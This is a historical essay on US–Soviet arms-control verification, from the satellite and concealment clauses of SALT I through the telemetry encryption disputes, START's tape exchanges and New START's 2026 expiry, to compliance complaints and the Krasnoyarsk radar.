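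The ground stations had a weaker legal position than the satellites in one respect, because they stood on the territory of governments that Moscow could pressure. The treaty gave some support to ground equipment. The two sides agreed to restrict large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, because they could help guide interceptors, but exempted radars used as national technical means. The exemption shows that the term covered more than satellites, but not that a listening post abroad was lawful.

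The Americans eventually gave up on an agreed interpretation. The agreed statements and common understandings published with the treaties do not address whether current practices were legal. But the Department of State (1972), in its 10 June letter submitting the treaties to the President, explained that the first paragraph "does not require changes from current operating practices and procedures". The Soviets had refused to let almost the same sentence go unanswered, so the United States put its interpretation on record in a domestic document, where Soviet delegates could not respond.

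The Soviets also made a concession. On 5 May 1972 their delegation, asked to confirm the location of missile-defence test ranges, replied that national means were enough to identify them. The Soviet range was in Kazakhstan, deep inside the country. After giving this answer and signing the first paragraph, the Soviet Union could still object to a particular device as espionage, but it could hardly go on claiming that watching its territory from a distance was wrong in itself. In return, it avoided the on-site inspections that Washington had demanded for more than twenty years.

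### Non-interference and anti-satellite weapons

In the second paragraph, each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". The Department of State gave the example of an orbiting satellite that the other side was using to verify the treaty. If either side suspected interference, it could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body the treaty created.

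The promise not to interfere with satellites may have been needed, because the Soviet Union was developing an anti-satellite weapon. It tested the weapon in October 1970, during the talks, using three of its own satellites, Cosmos 373, 374 and 375. The following month, a rocket malfunction left a new US Air Force missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. News of both events leaked, and the French press reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no sign that anyone had touched its own satellites, but NATO allies began to worry that an agreement might not ban interference. The office was more worried that people were discussing the subject at all, and asked for the CIA to remind American diplomats that the "fact of" reconnaissance was still secret.

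By December, Soviet negotiators were hinting at an understanding on non-interference, and American officials thought the Soviets wanted to protect their own satellites. That aim was compatible with building the anti-satellite weapon, since a country that wants its satellites left alone in peacetime may still want to be able to attack its rival's in a war.

The clause did not forbid the weapon. Testing it against one's own target does not interfere with another country's satellite, and the treaties do not limit developing or deploying interceptors for use in space against satellites. The Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. The Soviet Union stopped its tests after 1971 but resumed them in 1976, while the Interim Agreement was still in force, and in January 1977 President Ford ordered work on an American anti-satellite weapon. The Space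 Review raises the question of whether further Soviet development counted as interference. Given the clause's wording, it is hard to see how it could have, unless the weapon was used against an American satellite.

Harris thought that even an attack on a satellite might fall outside the ban. The clause protects devices while they check compliance with the treaty, but reconnaissance satellites also helped find targets, and the Soviets could have called that spying. Harris found "virtually no legal duty" to leave a satellite alone while it collected other intelligence. He also thought the Soviet Union had not accepted that years of peaceful overflight had created a custom in favour of reconnaissance.

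Harris's argument is stronger against destroying a satellite than against temporarily blinding or jamming it. A country that blinds or jams a satellite only while it passes over a war zone could claim that it has not interfered with verification, but a destroyed satellite can no longer photograph missile silos. The missile-warning satellite of November 1970 had less protection on any reading, because it was of very little use for monitoring a treaty.

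Both countries' reconnaissance satellites had flown unhindered for years before 1972, so the clause alone cannot explain their safety afterwards. The clause did add a known penalty. A Soviet attack on an American satellite, already a hostile act of uncertain legality, would now also have given the United States a reason to leave the treaties.

### Concealment and its exception

The third paragraph bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This was the largest Soviet concession in the clause, because the Soviet Union depended on secrecy far more than the United States did.

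The exception reduced the Soviet concession because it let both sides keep their "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The Soviet Union could therefore go on building submarines under solid roofs and loading missiles into their silos at night. This favored countries that already hid their work in 1972, since a country that had worked in the open would not have been allowed to start hiding it.

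Enforcing the clause therefore depended heavily on knowing what each side's practices had been in May 1972. If a cover appeared over a shipyard in 1974, American analysts needed older photographs to show that it was new. Submarines were the most obvious difficulty. On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation formally stated that the clause was particularly important for fitting out and berthing submarines. The published record lists this as a unilateral statement, meaning the Soviets did not commit themselves to it.

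The ban on concealment also applied only to what the treaties limited. Harris observed that the text could be read as permission to hide everything else, and that Soviet programmes to keep radio and radar emissions from American receivers began before the signing. A negotiator could answer that no Soviet government would have signed a general promise of openness. The narrow ban still helped with monitoring silos, though these were hard to hide anyway.

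### Why the agreement counted launchers

The Interim Agreement limits launchers rather than missiles or warheads, largely because satellites could photograph launchers. A launcher is a silo or pad on land or a launch tube in a submarine. Film from the first American reconnaissance satellites had made analysts so confident that they stated flatly in a 1968 intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. They believed they would have seen any new ones. They could not have said the same about spare missiles in a warehouse, which satellites could not photograph.

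The two forces were very different in size. According to a State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added no launchers since 1967. The negotiators froze both forces at roughly their existing levels. The table below is calculated from figures in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021), which reprints the agreement with a commentary.

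| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without trading in older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Largest possible trade | 54 | 210 |
| Land-based launchers after the trade | 1,000 | about 1,408 |
| Submarine launchers after the trade | 710 | 950 |
| Total after the trade | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

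The total stays the same because a country could add a new launcher at sea only by giving up an older one. The table assumes that it gave up launchers on land, although it could also retire tubes on older submarines. The Soviet Union had to begin dismantling an older launcher no later than the day it sent its 741st submarine launcher to sea trials. Photographs from above could show both a submarine leaving port and a launch site being torn up.

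The Soviet figure for land-based launchers is an American estimate, and the agreement contains no number for them. Article I only forbids either side to start building more. American analysts had to notice any new silo being dug, but they did not need a Soviet declaration or a perfect count of existing silos. The ban was therefore much easier to monitor than a ceiling would have been, and it spared the Soviet Union from handing over a list of its missiles.

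Launchers were less satisfactory as a measure of military strength. The agreement did not cover mobile launchers, which could move between photographs. The American delegation wanted to ban them because they were hard to verify, but the Soviets refused, so the delegation could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Silo size was another difficulty. To stop the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, the two sides agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. But if both the width and the depth grow by 15 per cent, the volume grows by about 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52), and even at 10 per cent it grows by a third. A larger silo can hold a larger missile, which can carry more. The Americans also asked for a common definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviets would not agree to one.

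The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to attack several targets. Converting 500 silos from single-warhead missiles to Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, would add 1,000 warheads without changing the count of land-based launchers, 1,054. The Department of State told the President that the agreement did not prohibit this conversion, or the fitting of submarines with the new Poseidon missile, which also carried several warheads.

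Satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. American officials therefore considered banning multiple-warhead tests, in which a missile releases several objects in space. But American reconnaissance satellites also released several objects in space when they ejected their film capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT satellites carried two capsules each, and the new HEXAGON satellite, which would photograph large areas in more detail than CORONA, would carry four.

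In October 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office explained why his staff could not write a ban on missile tests that exempted the film capsules dropped by reconnaissance satellites. A film capsule normally slows down high in the atmosphere, whereas a warhead keeps most of its speed, but engineers could test a warhead with almost any weight or drag. The time and place of release and the means of propulsion did not reliably distinguish the two either. A ban broad enough to cover the missile tests would also have covered the satellites meant to verify it.

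Another officer at the National Reconnaissance Office, Captain John Meceda, thought that such a ban would bind only the United States, since Congress would not pay for secret tests and the Soviet government could carry them out anyway. Better instruments could only partly answer this argument, because it was about trust. The problem of verification was real but also convenient, since the Americans were ahead in warheads and Nixon had tied a MIRV ban to on-site inspection, which Moscow was unlikely to accept. By 1977 Perry had no doubt that national technical means could tell a missile with MIRVs from a similar one with a single warhead. If both governments had wanted a limit, they might have found a workable one, at least on the number of missiles of each type.

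Harris thought that, as a result, negotiators tended to limit what satellites could count, even where other things mattered more. He also thought the protected subjects were a shrinking share of what determined the strategic balance, which increasingly depended on accuracy, warheads and new kinds of defence.

### Doubts among the satellite operators

As the talks proceeded, an officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote that Coyle had to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence" about what the satellites could do. In early 1971 another officer complained that other agencies were speaking for the office on verification, and the office asked to be a formal consultant to the working group that prepared the American positions.

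These warnings are more credible because they ran against the office's interest. Verification was a good argument for buying satellites, so an office concerned only with its budget would have encouraged the negotiators. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON to save money, then reversed the decision partly because CIA analysts showed that the American proposals for SALT depended on HEXAGON's photographs.

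The office had also estimated how many satellite launches monitoring might require. It planned an average of four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT launches a year. In the worst case it would need six of each, at an additional cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. The extra HEXAGONs would photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile missile defences, and the extra GAMBITs would photograph naval targets every two months. In April 1972 the office delivered a computer simulation that assumed launches would not increase. It showed that monitoring the treaty could, in some circumstances, reduce coverage of other targets.

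HEXAGON's operators worried little about new missile-defence sites, since the satellite would probably photograph one under construction. They worried more that the Soviets might secretly upgrade an anti-aircraft missile to stop ballistic missiles. CIA analysts thought the Soviet SA-5 was built to shoot down aircraft, but some American defence technologists feared it could be upgraded in this way. In June 1970, during the talks, a Soviet official confirmed that the conversion would require replacing practically every component. This reassured the Americans about the SA-5, but the ABM Treaty still banned giving any anti-aircraft missile a missile-defence role.

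The United States unilaterally declared which tests it would treat as evidence of a conversion, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile at an incoming warhead. Allen, by then a major general in charge of satellite programmes, pointed out in August 1972 that this amounted to a promise to detect such tests. He doubted that this would be easy, because photographs would seldom help unless analysts could recognise the buildings where the nuclear warheads were kept. Telemetry might not help either, because crews often fired operational anti-aircraft missiles without transmitting any.

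## Missile test signals, from interception to exchange

Long-range missiles gave American analysts better material than the anti-aircraft missiles that worried Allen. A test missile does not survive its flight, so it radios its measurements to engineers on the ground as it flies, and American antennas could pick up the same signals. The 1972 treaties did not mention these signals. SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, limited how far each side could encode them.

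### What the signals contain

A Soviet intercontinental missile transmitted about 50 channels of data during a test, according to Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. For arms control, one of the most useful was the rate at which the engines burned fuel. Multiplying that rate by the speed of the exhaust gives the thrust, and dividing the thrust by the missile's acceleration gives its mass at that moment:

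mass = (fuel burned per second × exhaust speed) / acceleration

If the engines burn 100 kilograms a second and expel the gas at 3,000 metres a second, the thrust is 300,000 newtons. If the missile's own instruments show an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, its mass is 10,000 kilograms. The same calculation at ignition gives the launch-weight. When the last stage burns out, subtracting its empty weight from the result gives the throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. An American official told Robinson that without the fuel data it would be hard to determine range, launch-weight or throw-weight.

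The signals could also help analysts count warheads. A missile with MIRVs carries them on a small powered platform that manoeuvres before releasing each one, and onboard instruments record the manoeuvres.

Soviet crews fired their missiles from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, towards the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific, and the Americans listened from near both ends of the flight path. In the late 1950s the CIA set up its first site in Iran at one of the Shah's hunting palaces, according to The Space Review. Near Kamchatka, the United States had antennas on the Alaskan island of Shemya. It also sent two converted ships into the Pacific several times a year when it expected tests, according to RallyPoint's *cold war telint stonehouse part 6 of 6*.

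The radio signals from missile tests were a more vulnerable source than photographs because the Soviet Union could encode them whenever it liked, but could not make a silo disappear. RAND's Robert Perry warned in *Breakout Warning* (1977), another secret study for the arms control agency, that all American technical means except imagery were "ultimately dependent on Soviet cooperation".

### Counting by tested type

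SALT II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), made test signals more important. Cameras could not count the warheads on a missile, so the treaty counted each missile by what its owner had tested. Once a country had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even one that carried a single warhead. The same applied to launchers. Analysts who had observed one such test could therefore classify every missile of that type without looking inside hundreds of silos.

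Both sides accepted that the rule overcounted MIRV launchers. At the Soviet missile fields of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the treaty counted every launcher as a MIRV launcher, so the Americans did not have to work out which silos held which missile. If either side later converted launchers, it had to make those for MIRVed missiles look different from the outside. Each side could have a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. No more than 1,200 could be MIRV launchers, and no more than 820 of those could be on land.

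The treaty barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type, though it did not limit the total number of warheads. The limit for the Soviet RS-20, which the Americans called the SS-18, was ten. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven but had never entered service with more than three, and the United States declared that it had no plans to exceed three. The limit also covered simulated releases, so an RS-20 could not perform the maneuver for releasing an eleventh warhead, even if it had no eleventh warhead to release.

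Other rules required measurements as well as counts. A single-warhead missile with a device for aiming its warhead had to carry a warhead weighing at least half the missile's throw-weight. Otherwise a missile able to lift 1,000 kilograms could fly with a 300-kilogram warhead, and its owner might later add two more. Each side could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile, and it had to be light. Any missile that differed from existing types by more than five per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight counted as new. Photographs might show a change in length, but they could not show a missile's weight.

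The treaty also counted bombers by type, so every plane of a heavy bomber type counted unless its owner could show, by visible differences, that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev planes as tankers and had to modify them within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The negotiators also closed the gap in the 1972 rule on silos by limiting the total increase in volume to 32 per cent, about what a 15 per cent increase in width alone would produce (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32).

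The two governments also agreed to keep a shared record of their numbers, which the 1972 agreement had lacked. Each could now compare the other's declaration with what it saw.

### The bargain over encryption

The United States considered encrypting its own missile test signals before it complained about Soviet encryption. In July 1972, two months after the ABM Treaty was signed in Moscow, the CIA official David S. Brandwein learned that the US Air Force planned to encrypt the telemetry of all American missile tests by 1974. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein* (Brandwein, 1972), he told a superior he was "really worried" and wanted the Air Force to change its plans. A message attached to the note included a question about whether the plan would violate the treaty's ban on deliberate concealment. The CIA also had a practical concern, because American encryption would have made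 it harder to object if the Soviets did the same.

The United States later took the position that neither side could conceal more than it had when it signed the 1972 agreements. On 29 July 1978 the Soviet Union encoded much of the data from an SS-18 test, using a code that changed every time and made the signals almost impossible to decipher. That autumn the Americans asked for a ban on encoding but did not get one.

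Soviet negotiators argued that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. They had a reasonable case for keeping some of it secret, because much of the data concerned things the treaty did not limit, such as accuracy. American officials conceded the point on accuracy, partly because they had a secret way to measure it without telemetry. But the treaty did limit throw-weight, which telemetry helped measure, so it was hard to argue that all telemetry was irrelevant.

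Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Gromyko, by then foreign minister, worked out the compromise just before Christmas. On 22 December, Gromyko stressed that the Soviet draft created a real obligation and that the Standing Consultative Commission could handle disputes about it (Vance, 1978, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*). He had not yet admitted that withholding telemetry could impede verification. The next day Vance told him that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance reported that Gromyko "did not contradict" this (1978, *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*). Washington was relying on Soviet silence, as it had tried to do over the satellites in 1972.

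The final text let each side choose how to transmit its test data, including in code. But neither could deliberately deny the other the data "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The treaty did not list the channels this ban covered.

On 21 December, before the treaty was signed and while Vance and Gromyko were meeting, the Soviet Union encoded signals from another SS-18 test. According to a New York Times report, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979), the administration told Moscow that the new provision would forbid this kind of encoding, and had received no answer by the end of January. Some American officials accused Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, of exaggerating the importance of the data and so damaging the chances of a treaty.

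One American negotiator, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the result a "Catch 22". In his account, the Soviets promised not to encode anything the treaty covered, then refused to let it cover what the Americans wanted to know. He exaggerated when he called the clause meaningless, because SALT II did limit launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of warheads. But he was right that the clause could protect only data that someone could tie to a particular limit. None of the limits mentioned fuel flow, for example.

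The Soviet Union was also developing a capsule that could get around the clause. It would record the data on tape and drop by parachute during the flight, so the missile would not need to broadcast anything. Robinson reported that the draft treaty did not specifically forbid such a capsule.

### Satellites admitted, listening posts lost

The Carter administration had to persuade the Senate that it could detect cheating, but the "fact of" rule kept its satellites officially secret. In 1978 Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States flew photographic satellites, so his officials could openly cite the main source of evidence on silos and submarines. But the admission did little to show that the United States could verify limits on throw-weight and warheads, for which photographs provided the weakest evidence.

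The photographs had also become a less secure source. The same year, the administration learned that the Soviet Union had obtained a manual for the newest American reconnaissance satellite, the KH-11. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that until then Soviet officials had not known it took pictures. If he was right, they had not been hiding things from it.

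Early in 1979, amid the revolution in Iran, the CIA lost its two listening posts near the Soviet border. With the help of satellites, the posts had monitored most Soviet missile tests and supplied the missiles' length, diameter and launch weight, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky*. They were hard to replace because the missiles' radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a missile from a distant antenna until it has climbed high enough. That height is roughly the square of the distance between antenna and missile, divided by the earth's diameter. A sea-level antenna 1,000 kilometres away can pick up a missile only above about 80 kilometres. At 2,000 kilometres away, the missile must climb above 300 kilometres, and by then it has burned most of its fuel.

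Graham said that the posts had also kept a 24-hour watch, so the Americans knew when to direct satellites and aircraft at a test. The administration wanted to fill the gap with U-2 planes flying from Pakistan. The planes had much less sensitive antennas and would need warning of each test, which the posts had provided. The United States was also cutting off aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment plant, so its use of bases there was in doubt. Graham thought new sites in Turkey would be nearly useless because the Caucasus mountains stood in the way.

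NZPA-Reuter's *Doubt over S.A.L.T* reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told a sceptical senator the United States might have adequate facilities within a year. Brown also confirmed that the CIA thought full recovery could take up to five years. The estimates are compatible because Brown was talking about catching large-scale cheating and the CIA about recovering everything it had lost. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, so if recovery took five years, the United States might have lacked full coverage for most of the treaty's life.

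The administration then released secret data to show that it had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to Kamchatka without the posts in Iran, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*. This showed that the Americans could still follow a flight, but not that they could read the signals from its first minutes, when a missile transmits much of the evidence about its weight.

Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) argued that American surveillance was good enough to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. Many senators were not convinced, and Joseph Biden, then a member of the Foreign Relations Committee, expected verification to decide the vote. Doubts about verification weakened support for the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it because Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and Carter asked Senate leaders on 3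 January 1980 to delay the debate.

### The argument over "impedes"

Both governments said they would respect the unratified treaty, and the Soviet Union kept encoding its missile test signals. By 1984 the Americans were complaining about encoding in tests of three new missiles, the land-based SS-24 and SS-25 and one for submarines. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz 1985) describes a secret 1984 American report, which said the United States had no other normally available source for the missing data.

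When the Americans raised the SS-25 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Soviet commissioner denied concealing data and added that neither side was strictly bound by an unratified treaty. He also asked which information the Americans were unable to pick up. The question was fair, because under the agreed wording encoding broke the rule only if it impeded verification. Whether it did depended on the limits of American equipment, which only the Americans knew. But an honest answer would have shown the Soviet Union where American antennas failed, and the United States refused to give one.

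SALT II allowed the Soviet Union one new type of missile, and the SS-24 had already used that allowance, so the SS-25 would violate the treaty if it was also new. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, which was critical of Moscow, claimed that the Soviets encoded more than 90 per cent of the SS-25's test data to stop the Americans from establishing whether it was. The answer depended partly on the missile's weight, and the evidence about its weight was in the encoded data. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the treaty, citing encryption among other violations.

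Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, told Gertz that the Americans had built their collection systems without asking how the Soviets would respond once they knew about them. The Soviets might, for example, send false information on a channel they knew the Americans monitored. Normal test signals offer some protection against this because the missile's own engineers need accurate data from them. That protection disappears if the engineers can record the true data on tape and broadcast something else.

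### Handing over the tapes

START I, signed in 1991, imposed a general duty of openness in place of the earlier rule against encoding that impeded verification. It defined telemetry as data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight or records "for subsequent recovery", which included data in the parachute capsules. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side had to take measurements on board during every test of a long-range missile and broadcast them unencrypted, with limited exceptions. It also had to give the other side copies of the tapes, the acceleration profiles and the data needed to interpret them.

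These rules removed the difficulty that had deadlocked the commission. The Americans no longer had to say which channels they could not hear, because the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had to give them the data from nearly every channel. Each side also had to explain its data, because a tape is of little use to someone who does not know which channel shows fuel flow and in what units. The two sides supplied each other with playback equipment under the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*. Each could still check the tapes against the broadcasts its own antennas picked up, so the exchange supplemented interception.

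The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred each side from publishing the data the other had provided. Moscow therefore shared its test results with its main rival while withholding them from other countries and the public.

Russia resisted keeping the system in the next treaty, New START, and the dispute helped delay the talks. The treaty, signed in 2010, kept a much smaller exchange. Its annex, published by the U.S. Defense Department, provided for recordings, summaries and interpretive data in an amount the parties would agree on, but excluded data that originated in the warheads. The Daily Signal, a critic of New START, complained that the two sides had agreed to exchange data on only one test a year. It expected Russia to choose tests of old missiles and encode the signals from new ones.

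The complaint was fair if the purpose was to learn about new Russian missiles. But the exchange mattered less for verifying New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could check these numbers on site. The treaty did not limit throw-weight, so checking its main limits no longer depended on the tapes.

### After February 2026

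Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No agreement now requires either country to send its test signals unencrypted or to hand over recordings. Each can still try to intercept the other's signals, as it did before 1972, but both are free to encrypt them.

When New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By October, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, there were no formal limits, no tacit understandings and no negotiations on new limits. Some Cold War agreements on reducing the risk of accidental war remained, such as one from 1971, but they do not limit weapons. President Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time, but Washington was not interested because China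 was expanding its arsenal.

The United States wants China in any new agreement, and Russia says talks cannot ignore British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's (2026) *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

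## Compliance disputes and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 treaties let the United States and the Soviet Union watch each other, and the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise suspicious activity. In the 1970s, American and Soviet officials settled most of their complaints there in private. In 1983, an American satellite found a large radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was legal and did not agree unconditionally to dismantle it until 1989.

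### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under the treaty, the commission considered questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Either side could volunteer information to reassure the other, and the commission also wrote the procedures for dismantling weapons. It could not rule that either side had broken the treaty, so a complaint ended when both governments were satisfied or when the one that had made it dropped it.

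Two successive American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, described this work to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing the government later declassified. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever advisers it wanted, and they met in Geneva at least twice a year. Before the Americans raised a complaint, officials from several agencies reviewed the intelligence and the president decided whether to go ahead. An intelligence officer on the delegation advised on protecting sources and methods.

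Under the commission's rules, neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal valued this privacy because it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders concluded that the treaty was falling apart. But voters had to take the results on trust. Senator Charles Percy remarked that senators could only form a judgment and then try to convince their constituents that they were convinced.

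Graybeal also warned that the Soviets might use the sessions to find out how much the Americans could see. He expected telemetry to be one of the most dangerous subjects for this reason, and the later dispute over the SS-25 proved him right.

### Complaints of the 1970s

By September 1979 the United States had raised eight complaints and the Soviet Union five. Graybeal considered the American complaint about air-defence radars the most important to American security. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed the radar of the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile operating at the Sary Shagan test range during tests of missile defences. The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase, and the Americans' unilateral definition exempted radars used only for range safety or for measuring a test. The Americans did not know whether the SA-5 radar was being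 used only for those purposes.

The United States took the matter to the commission, which first heard compliance complaints in early 1975, and the Soviet Union soon stopped the tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) objected that the Soviets had by then run more than a dozen, enough to learn what they wanted. The State Department found no sign that they had tested the SA-5 missile itself against ballistic missiles, which weakens the charge that they were converting the whole system.

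In 1978 the two sides agreed on a secret definition of testing in an ABM mode. *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a book that argued for keeping the treaty, reproduces the part that the American government later described. An air-defence radar that only tracked a missile was not being tested in an ABM mode unless an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. The two sides also promised not to test both kinds of equipment together at the same range. Somewhat different Soviet activity led to another understanding in 1985. In February 1990 the American government still accused the Soviet Union of "probably" violating the treaty as judged by the 1972 American statement, but conceded that it knew of no violation of the agreed definition.

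Another complaint involved roughly 150 new silos that American satellites spotted in 1973. The Interim Agreement banned new missile launchers, and the silos had blow-away doors and suspension equipment, as launchers did. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch control centres, which the agreement allowed. They eventually laid out parts of the silos where American satellites could photograph them, and the United States closed the matter in 1977. Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviets would have risked installing 150 illegal missiles in plain view.

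Sometimes the Soviet Union reported more than the Americans had seen. In 1975 the CIA expected it to declare six submarine launchers at sea above the limit of 740, which would oblige it to dismantle six older ones. The Soviets declared 23, and when the analysts checked again, they found that the Soviet figure was right. The following year the Soviets fell behind in dismantling 41 older launchers and admitted it before the Americans could complain. Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation of the commission's procedures that he knew of.

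The Soviet complaint that Graybeal thought legitimate was about Minuteman silos. From 1973, American crews rebuilding the silos put up temporary shelters to keep off rain and snow. The shelters also hid the work from Soviet satellites, and the Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press report, the United States halved the size of the shelters and the Soviets dropped the matter. In 1977 the Americans made a similar complaint about a net over a missile launcher at a Soviet test range. The Soviets replied that the agreement did not apply, but then took the net down.

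The commission could do much less when the two sides had never agreed on a rule. The Soviet Union replaced its SS-11 missile, which had a volume of about 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. The SS-19 was a heavy missile by the American definition, but the Soviets had never accepted that definition and kept their silos within the agreed dimensions. Graybeal told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the text bound Moscow.

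In 1982 the American government still reported that every Soviet activity it had questioned had either stopped or proved less worrying once more information was available. Two years later the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "continuing pattern" of violations. In 1985 its defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission an "Orwellian memory-hole." That was unfair to the commission's record on the silos and the SA-5 radar, but by then it had failed to resolve the much larger case of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

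### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed two ten-storey buildings near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. They were the transmitter and receiver of a phased-array radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, American analysts concluded that construction had begun several years earlier and that the Soviets must have planned the radar at least five years before the discovery.

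The ABM Treaty allowed each country to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The negotiators chose this rule because large radars take years to build, longer than any other part of a nationwide missile defence. A country that already had these radars inland could leave the treaty and add interceptors comparatively quickly. A radar on the border that faces outward can warn of an attack, but it covers little of the country behind it, so it is much less useful for directing interceptors there.

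The Krasnoyarsk radar broke both parts of the rule. It stood about 740 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced away from it. Soviet territory extended almost 3,000 miles (4,800 kilometres) in the direction the radar faced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

Satellite photographs could show where a radar stood and which way it faced, but not directly what it was for. This mattered because the treaty did not restrict radars that tracked objects in space. When the United States raised the case in the commission in the autumn of 1983, the Soviets claimed this exemption.

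The claim did not fit the evidence. The radar closely resembled eight others that the Soviet Union had built or was building for early warning, and its antennas had the right tilt for detecting missiles coming over the horizon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* noted that its orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. By December 1986 a Soviet official had conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland, but the Soviet government kept to its claim in public.

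### How the evidence came out

The discovery became public before the commission had discussed it, so the commission's privacy did little to contain the dispute. On 5 August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) described the satellite photographs and criticised the Reagan administration for staying silent. The administration publicly called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and dropped the qualification in February 1985, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

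At first, outsiders depended on what American officials told them or leaked. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite picture of the site from Space Media Network, a commercial Swedish company. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the picture, which came from neither government in the dispute, appeared to confirm the American account.

That September the Soviets let a team from the US Congress inspect the site, although the treaty did not require them to. The team confirmed that the installation was an early-warning radar, though Anthony Battista, one of its technical experts, said it would have been "not a very good one". The buildings were unfinished and poorly built, with ordinary windows on most floors, outside power supplies and no protection against nuclear blast. These findings undermined the more serious fear of some American officials and experts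 that the radar would become the "battle manager" of a nationwide defence, directing interceptors towards incoming warheads.

Its reported frequency pointed to the same conclusion. Radars of this class worked at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern radars that direct interceptors. Low-frequency radars are good at detecting distant missiles, but they track less accurately, and nuclear explosions can easily blind them. The Soviet Union most likely chose the site to save money. To close the same gap legally, it would have needed one or even two radars in north-eastern Siberia, far from the main transport routes.

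### Six years of bargaining

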